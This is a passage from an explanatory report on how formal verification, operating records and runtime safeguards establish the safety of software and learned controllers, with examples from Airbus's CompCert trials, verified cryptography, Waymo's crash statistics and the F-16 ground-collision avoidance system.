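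A version with 512 million parameters, trained partly on synthetic images, classified 92.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, with 81.7 percent certified against changes of size up to 36/255. That beats the ordinary seven-layer network, but the model is much larger and the guarantee is modest. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2 steps produces a change about three times that size, and at nearly that size (108/255) the certified share was 55.8 percent. On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark with a thousand classes, the largest model classified 57.0 percent of images correctly, far below what ordinary networks score, and had 41.2 percent certified at 36/255.

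### A proved compiler at Airbus

Flight-control software shows that verification doesn't always reduce performance, even though it did in the image results. Airbus builds much of this software from a library of small *symbols*, such as additions and filters. An automatic tool turns engineers' diagrams into C code made of these symbols, and a commercial compiler turns the C into machine code. Aviation rules require evidence that the machine code matches the source, but Airbus could not inspect the compiler, and verifying the whole compiled program would have been too slow and expensive. Airbus therefore switched off all the compiler's optimisations, so that each symbol produced one of a few predictable patterns of machine code, which engineers could test once.

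The resulting code was wasteful. To add two numbers, it loaded both from memory, added them and stored the result, even if the next symbol needed it. An optimising compiler could often keep the numbers in the processor and reduce four instructions to one.

CompCert, the compiler whose proved middle stage survived the bug hunt described earlier, gave Airbus a way to optimise code without losing the evidence. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial on about 2,500 files. CompCert cut the worst-case execution time, a safe upper estimate of how long the code can take to run, by 12.0 percent compared with the unoptimised code. The commercial compiler with every optimisation on cut it by 18.4 percent.

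Whether the proof slowed the software depends on the code used for comparison. CompCert's code was about 8 percent slower than the fully optimised commercial code, partly because CompCert attempts only basic optimisations. But Airbus had no practical way to certify the commercial compiler with its optimisations on, so its real alternative was the unoptimised code, and the proof let it use faster code than that.

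*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, reports a similar result from a larger trial in 2012. Using CompCert to compile about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program, cut the average worst-case time per task by 10.6 percent. The slowest modules gained only 3.8 percent, because many of them spend their time waiting for other hardware. Even with CompCert, verification still constrained the choice of hardware, since verifiability was one reason for choosing the processor, a single-core model much simpler than modern multi-core ones.

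Airbus engineers warned in 2011 that getting a compiler through the aviation rules would be very arduous. In March 2026, about 15 years after the speed gain became known, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had qualified for a flight computer on the ATR 42/72, a regional airliner. The project called the qualification "a huge effort". For the first time, a developer of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a particular compiler. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, says that proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the machine code (*Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, Aerospace Innovations).

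### Verified cryptography

A proof adds no instructions to the program it describes, so the program need not run any slower. A proof can also let engineers use optimisations that would otherwise be too risky. The fastest cryptographic code is written by hand for a particular processor, with its instructions rearranged in ways that make it hard to review. One mistake can expose the data it protects. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) calls this benefit of proof "fearless performance optimization".

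A recent example is ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Amazon's engineers ran its low-level code through a program that searches for the fastest order of instructions, then proved the result correct. According to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, the new version ran 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous implementations on Amazon's own processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. ICMC's *Fast, Formal, FIPS* (2026) reports that Amazon has put this version into a library that performs billions of cryptographic operations a day.

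These speed-ups come from the optimisation, and the same fast code could have been written without a proof. The results show that the proof did not slow the code, and that it made an aggressive rewrite acceptable to a cautious deployer. The gain was much smaller when Amazon verified AES-XTS, an encryption method. *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports speeds close to or slightly better than the original for typical inputs. The proof was the largest in that library so far.

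Browsers use verified code too. OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* lists verified code in NSS, the library Firefox uses, and in BoringSSL, which Google uses in Chrome. Polubelova, who worked on the verified library HACL\*, describes that work as closing the performance gap with fast unverified code. Some HACL\* algorithms are in NSS and WireGuard, a program for private network connections.

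Cryptography is unusually well suited to verification because, as *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* points out, its basic routines are short, depend on little other code and have clear specifications. Even so, Amazon's ML-KEM code is only partly verified. According to Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC Deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, the hand-written assembly has a full correctness proof, but the proofs for much of the C code cover only properties such as memory safety. Work was still under way to prove that the code's running time does not leak the key.

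### AI-written proofs

In software like this, the main cost of verification is labour, and AI is reducing it quickly. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher describes using Claude to write a 7,800-line correctness proof in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. The article gives other examples:

- A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, with more than 100,000 lines of proof, in a matter of weeks.
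- Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move in less than a month.

A wrong proof does little harm in this kind of work, because the proof checker rejects it and the AI can try again.

AI also helps maintain proofs. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs, since a small change to a program can break many of them. Language models are good at making these scattered repairs. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust, verifying the code as it goes and keeping the proofs current as engineers tune it for new hardware. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language of that name, quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The engineers don't have to write in a special style to suit the verifier, so as proofs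 take less work, verification is also becoming less restricted to simple designs.

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, takes this further. De Moura, who created Lean, argues that once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software, verification stops being a cost at all, and months of testing for some products could shrink to hours. That had not happened by May 2026, when Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, wrote that verified code was still expensive enough to be rare in production. Free proofs would also leave some costs untouched. They would not shorten the 79-metre following distance, because that cost comes from the assumptions.

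### Why specifications are still expensive

A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but it does not establish that the theorem is the one people needed. ClawdBytes' *When AI Writes the Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) recounts how Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The main result was a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that stored every file without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem. Somebody has to notice such gaps and decide which other properties matter. The proof also covered only the converted code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the Lean software that runs it.

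Checking a specification takes longer as the system grows. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the AI wrote proofs largely on its own, but people still had to confirm that each formal statement meant what they intended. The statement may be a few lines for a mathematical theorem, but it can be a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. Succinct still found checking those lines much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that much of the work before the proof goes into choosing the right abstractions, restructuring code and analysing requirements.

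After finishing a proof, Amazon's engineers still ask whether the specifications match the requirements, according to a talk by Amazon Web Services (2026). For ML-KEM, a published standard supplies most of the requirements. A carmaker that wants to prove that its following distance is safe has no such standard until a regulator decides how hard to assume the car in front might brake.

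## How far a record of good performance can replace a proof

When a proof is too expensive, or nobody can write the specification, deployers have to rely on the system's past performance. A good record is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against very rare ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n runs without failing. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would give such a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

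p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on a system's failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such systems would complete n runs without a failure. The bound does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 3/n.

The simulated car controller that passed 1,000 test runs could therefore still fail as often as 3 times in 1,000. The pole controller failed from 12 of 100 million starting positions, so testers would need about 25 million runs without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to the true rate.

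Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls have aimed for a failure rate of about one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies, running day and night.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argued in 1993 that there was no practical way to show by testing that such software was reliable enough. One method it considered was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd would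 take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. If two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system will fail about 300 times as often as its designers calculated, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the problem.

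Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers would need little more than a year to check a program that gets one input a day. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which get ten or more inputs a second.

By the same argument, no experiment can establish that proved software fails less often at these failure rates than software written some other way. A deployer who prefers the proof has to rely on reasoning about what it covers. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

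### Choosing between two tools

Most deployers worry about failures that happen often enough to count. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that flag a dangerous finding on scans. One has been verified to meet its specification, but long use has established that it still misses 10 cases in 10,000. The other is unverified and missed 6 cases in a trial of 10,000.

To find the upper bound when there have been some failures, we look for the expected number of misses, m, at which a result this good or better would have only a 5 percent chance. For k observed misses, m solves

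e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

This gives m = 3 when k = 0, which is the rule of three again, and m = 11.8 when k = 6. The unverified tool could be missing as many as 11.8 cases in 10,000, so the trial has not shown that it is better.

| Cases in the trial | Misses | Misses per 10,000 | Upper bound per 10,000 | Shown to beat 10 per 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 9.2 | Yes |
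| 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 11.8 | No |
| 20,000 | 12 | 6 | 9.7 | Barely |
| 100,000 | 60 | 6 | 7.4 | Yes |

The hospital's best estimate in the second row is still that the unverified tool misses fewer cases, 6 against 10, so it shouldn't conclude that the tool is worse. A tool that truly misses 6 in 10,000 would have only a 29 percent chance of passing the smaller trial, because passing requires 4 misses or fewer. So a hospital that insists on 95 percent confidence from a trial of that size will usually reject the better tool.

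The calculation also assumes that the verified tool's miss rate is known exactly. If that rate had also come from a trial, with 10 misses in 10,000 cases, then even 60 misses in 100,000 by the unverified tool would not establish that it is better, because two equally good tools would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

A total can also hide what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car's plan. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. The paper shows that if the records don't distinguish these failures, an assessor can be dangerously optimistic even when trying to use the data cautiously.

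### When the record stops applying

These calculations assume that failures are independent, that conditions of use stay the same, and that nobody changes the software.

Suppose the 60 misses came in six groups of ten, each from a hospital whose scanner caused the tool to miss cases. The trial then contains six independent failures instead of sixty. The upper bound is 11.8 groups, or 118 misses in 100,000 cases. That is 11.8 per 10,000, which is no better than the bound from the small trial.

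A fleet of cars running the same software has this problem on a larger scale. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but if a city introduces a road sign that the software misreads, every car in the fleet may misread it on the same day. Even a record of millions of miles would not reveal the fault beforehand, because the cars had never encountered the sign.

An update causes a different problem, because the new version has no record of its own. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a falling failure rate doesn't mean every update is an improvement, though developers might cite a long trend as evidence. If the latest update made the car worse, a forecast based on the trend would stay optimistic until the next failure.

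They also warn against the popular practice of measuring progress by how often safety drivers take over from test cars. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes overlook a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch it less closely, so takeovers could become rarer partly because drivers are missing dangers.

### "Driving to Safety"

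In 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That year, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They compared the cars with US human drivers, whose rates in 2013 were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

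| What the cars must demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

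The first figure comes from the rule of three. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before putting cars on sale. They recommended combining other kinds of testing with pilot projects, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

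Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger than the one they imagined. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says its driverless taxis drive more than 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times the pace of the imagined fleet. At this pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of learned components, still calls it infeasible to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes through mileage alone.

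The number of miles needed also depends on the size of the improvement. An 80 percent reduction in crashes takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20 percent reduction. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Yet Waymo's researchers reported 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

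### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives the company's comparison with human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
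|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The company also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists. These figures count everyone hurt in a crash, in any vehicle or on foot, regardless of who was at fault.

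Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 3 serious crashes, the upper bound used for the two tools is 7.8, which is 87 percent below the human figure. The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed close to the 80 percent that researchers found at 7.1 million miles, although Waymo has changed its software many times since then. This gives some reassurance about updates as a group, but it doesn't show that the next one will be safe. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

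It is harder to judge whether the comparison is fair. The human figures come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, weighted toward the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They leave out freeways and don't adjust for the time of day. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74 percent.

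The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment, but it depends on very few crashes. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent. Waymo marks the severity of a crash as unknown if it can't get a police report in time.

The comparison group also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car is a tougher standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re made the comparison with Waymo, so it was not fully independent.

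The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a more independent check in July 2026. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies must file and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

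The results varied by city. The police-reportable crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say the results apply only to the driverless cars they studied.

IIHS criticizes the data more than the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors, and Waymo's rate depends on the company's own figure. Reading every report by hand also won't be practical as fleets grow. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also stresses how hard the driverless data are to sort through.

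For deaths alone, the question is still open. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison and does not publish one. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of what the rule of three requires. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes motorways and motorcycles. Waymo also cites a simulation that replayed fatal crashes from one Arizona city, in which its software avoided most of them, but this evidence depends on how accurate the simulation is.

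These studies support choosing Waymo's unverified system over the average human driver where it operates. None of them compares Waymo with a verified car, because nobody has a proof that covers a whole self-driving car in traffic. A carmaker choosing between Waymo's system and a more cautious one built around proved rules would need a comparison of those two systems.

### How partial proofs reduce the testing needed

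The rule of three doesn't take into account what the deployer knew before testing began. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses that knowledge without requiring assessors to claim to know more than they do. Zhao and colleagues apply it to RAND's question of how many miles without a death would show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers.

Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible death rate. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on those probabilities, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a record without deaths, the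 worst case puts the 90 percent exactly at the goal and the other 10 percent just above the human death rate, where miles without deaths give the least evidence against it.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the death rate the assessor wants to rule out. To reach 95 percent confidence, the odds must rise from θ/(1 − θ) to 19 to 1, which takes about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

miles without a death. At 90 percent prior confidence the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to about double, so 69 million miles are enough. At 10 percent, the car needs 476 million, far more than RAND's 275 million. At even odds the answer is 273 million, almost the same as RAND's, though the two kinds of confidence mean different things. At 95 percent the car needs no test miles at all.

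The method therefore depends much more on the prior, which partial proofs can help justify. Nobody can prove that a car's learned perception is correct, but engineers may be able to verify a simpler subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how many similarly verified systems later turned out to be free of safety faults. Researchers have found bugs in the unproved code around verified software, and a car has a lot of unproved code, which is a reason to be cautious about that number. Ninety percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a very strong belief, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify such beliefs.

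A good prior also doesn't help much once people die. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20 percent below the human one after 43 deaths. The conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence. No number of fatality-free miles can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the assessor started with no evidence that the system was safer than that goal.

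The same approach can estimate how many more miles a car needs after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95 percent claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million, or roughly five weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. At 80 percent it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor had strong reasons to trust the old version's design but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to a car that stays in the same city while the seasons change.

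Deployers can also use such calculations to decide how quickly to expand. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company starts with limited use and conservatively estimates its chance of completing the next stage without a failure. As the failure-free record gets longer, that estimate rises and the company can put more cars on the road. This puts fewer people at risk early on, when the evidence is weakest.

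## Putting a verified safeguard around an unverified system

A long failure-free record loses much of its value when the developer changes the software. Runtime assurance, in which a simple verified safeguard can take over from an unverified system, avoids part of this problem because the developer can change everything else without changing the safeguard.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents a verified safeguard as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety. Engineers have to verify only the safeguard, which serves only to keep the system within its limits. Verifying it doesn't get harder as the unverified controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they update that controller. The controller can be a neural network, ordinary software too complicated to prove correct, or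 a human pilot.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a common design of this kind. It has four parts:

- The *primary controller* does the task as well as it can, and nobody has to verify it.
- The *backup controller* only has to keep the system safe. It might do nothing except brake.
- The *monitor* predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the system.
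- The *switch* passes the command on if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.

Designers also need a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it regains control the moment the danger passes, the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. The backup can instead keep control until a further condition is met, such as the path staying clear for several seconds.

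Another kind of safeguard adjusts the command as little as possible instead of replacing it, so a request for hard acceleration might become a request for gentle acceleration. This takes more computing power, because the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters eliminate the flipping, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists flipping as one of the filters' problems. It prefers Simplex for systems with little computing power and little time to react.

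### The recoverable set

The monitor has to check whether the system is in the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. Checking only that nothing has gone wrong yet isn't enough. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Take a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. It is d metres away and moving at v metres per second, and the backup controller brakes at b. The car needs v²/2b metres to stop, so it is in the recoverable set if

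v² ≤ 2bd

If the backup brakes at 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 33.3 metres to stop. Suppose the car is 40 metres from an obstacle and a faulty neural network keeps commanding it to accelerate at 2 m/s². Ten times a second, the monitor calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later and whether it could still stop in time from there.

| Time | Distance now | Speed now | Distance after the command | Needed to stop after the command | Decision |
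|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 40.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 37.99 m | 34.00 m | Accept |
| 0.1 s | 37.99 m | 20.2 m/s | 35.96 m | 34.68 m | Accept |
| 0.2 s | 35.96 m | 20.4 m/s | 33.91 m | 35.36 m | Refuse and brake |

At the third check the car is still recoverable, but it would not be after another tenth of a second of acceleration. So the backup applies the brakes, and the car stops with 1.28 metres to spare.

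The car starts in the recoverable set. The switch accepts a command from the network only if the car will still be in the set afterwards. Otherwise it brakes, which also keeps the car in the set. This proves that the car never leaves the set, whatever the network outputs.

Few systems have such a convenient formula. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, but for complicated systems the region they can prove safe is often much smaller than the true one. A monitor that enforced a region as small as the one proved for the simulated drone would leave the primary controller very little room to operate. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check and switch to the backup controller just before the simulated recovery would fail. This method works better when the surroundings change, but small errors in the simulation add up over a long recovery.

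Simulation also removes the need to prove anything about the backup controller. If that controller fails to find a new safe recovery, the system can follow the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network could propose the recoveries, as long as the checker is sound.

### What the guarantee covers

In the braking example, the safeguard guarantees only that the car will not hit the obstacle in front of it. The car could still run a red light, and its emergency braking could cause the car behind to hit it.

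Separate safeguards can also interfere with each other. Suppose a drone is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the drone might cross the boundary while it climbs. A single system that considers both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more to build.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the assumed braking rate and the sensors. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the car in the table hits the obstacle at about 41 km/h. If the road is dry but the sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h. Engineers can allow for both errors by making the backup brake earlier. A monitor that assumes 4 m/s² requires 50 metres instead of 33 at 20 m/s, so on a dry road it will sometimes brake unnecessarily.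 Cautious assumptions had the same drawback for the following distance, but here it arises only when the car comes close to the limit.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring a safeguard's interference by how often it intervenes, how much it changes the command, and how close the system was to real danger. They also say a safeguard should add to some existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. A safeguard adds parts that can fail and code that somebody can attack. They advise against adding one if a simple controller can do the whole job or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

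F3269 was ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It puts most of the verification burden on the monitor, the backup and the switch, so that developers can use advanced controllers that could not themselves meet existing certification standards. The first version followed the Simplex design, and the second allowed other filters.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

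In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of Simplex. The pilot is the unverified primary controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up.

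Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same count in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two of its jets. Thirteen pilots is a small number, but there are few fighter pilots, and flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

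Earlier safeguards only warned the pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flying hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often found the warnings so premature that they ignored them or switched them off.

Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS too, so its designers had to make needless interventions rare. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three principles they followed, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots will switch off a system that annoys them, and it can't prevent a collision when it is off.

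To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers of Auto GCAS had them dive towards the ground at various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a recovery was acceptable if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. Auto GCAS usually acts 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before that moment. By then an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention prevents almost nothing the pilot wanted to do. This approach would work less well with a primary controller that could safely fly closer to the limit than people do, because there would be less time between its last useful manoeuvre and the backup's last chance to prevent a crash.

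The evidence on needless interventions is much thinner than the evidence on saves. A pilot from a US test squadron, defending the system in Fighter Sweep, recalled three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 flying hours. With so few events, the upper bound, calculated as for the hospital tools, is about 7.8 per 1,000 hours. Even at three per 1,000 hours, most interventions would be needless. Lockheed Martin says the system is on more than 600 US F-16s. If each flew just 100 hours a year, the fleet would have 180 nuisance fly-ups a year, compared with about one aircraft saved. Test pilots probably fly closer to the limits than most, so the real number of nuisance fly-ups could be lower.

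Auto GCAS is not verified in the strict sense. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened before, and much of the evidence for it comes from flight tests and its record in service. That target assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much might fly more aggressively, which would cancel some of the benefit.

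It also doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft, which account for 24 percent of F-16 losses. Pulling up could even cause one, so the Air Force's research laboratory developed a separate system to prevent them, which chooses from nine manoeuvres.

### Rule-based layers around a driving network

A carmaker can put a similar layer around a neural network that drives a car. The network proposes a path, and a checker with written rules, such as a minimum following distance, accepts the path or makes the car brake. A car can stop and stay where it is, which is an advantage over an aeroplane, which needs a safe place to circle. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger, so a backup for motorways has to do more than brake.

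In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested such a layer on a model of a small racing car. Other researchers had already verified that the car's neural network would steer it around a track without hitting the walls. Their specification did not include pedestrians or other cars, so the proof did not cover a person stepping onto the track.

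Pearce and colleagues kept the old network for steering and added rules for when the car could use it at full speed, instead of training and verifying a new one. If the car's laser scanner detects anything within 1.2 units straight ahead, the car has to leave its normal mode. It can return only after six readings in a row beyond that distance, which stops sensor noise from switching it back too early.

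At first the only other mode was an emergency stop. This was safe, but a car that stops for every object gives poor service, so a later version added a cautious mode for objects between 0.6 and 1.2 units away. In this mode the car slows down and follows the object, as long as it is moving slowly enough to stop in time. The extra mode recovers some of the lost performance but gives engineers another set of rules to check.

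### When the sensors miss something

The rules in the racing car use the same laser scanner as the neural network, so if the scanner misses a person, the car will neither steer around the person nor brake. This is the most serious objection to runtime assurance for vehicles that have to recognise their surroundings. Even a perfectly verified monitor will do nothing if its input shows an empty road.

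The F-16 mostly avoids the problem. Mountains don't move, and the pilot loads a terrain map before take-off, so the system needs only the aircraft's position and motion and doesn't have to recognise mountains in images. Its engineers still had to add checks on the navigation equipment, because a wrong reading could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Trains are an intermediate case, since engineers know where the signals are but the train has to read them. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated an automated train in a small shunting yard. They had verified its steering system on the assumption that it perceived everything correctly, and then connected it to a real image-recognition network. They tested two safeguards:

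- A *safety shield* uses a map of the yard. If the network finds no signal where there should be one, the train stops.
- A *certificate checker* examines each signal that the network reports. It uses conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as the right outlines, and rejects the report if it can't find them. The checker is small and predictable enough for engineers to certify by established methods.

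They ran each combination 500 times.

| Safeguards | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Certificate checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Safety shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| Both, but the checker cannot reject stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |

Without safeguards, the train hardly moved, which made it perfectly safe. The network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there, and the train stopped for them. Adding either safeguard was enough to get it moving.

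Adding the checker to the shield made the train considerably less safe. The checker rejected every false report, but it also rejected many correct ones. In some runs, the train correctly read a proceed signal, which then changed back to stop. The network read the change correctly, but the checker rejected the reading and the train ran past the signal. The shield didn't help because the train had already detected a signal at that position. When Gruteser and colleagues prevented the checker from rejecting stop signals, the result was close to that of the shield alone, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

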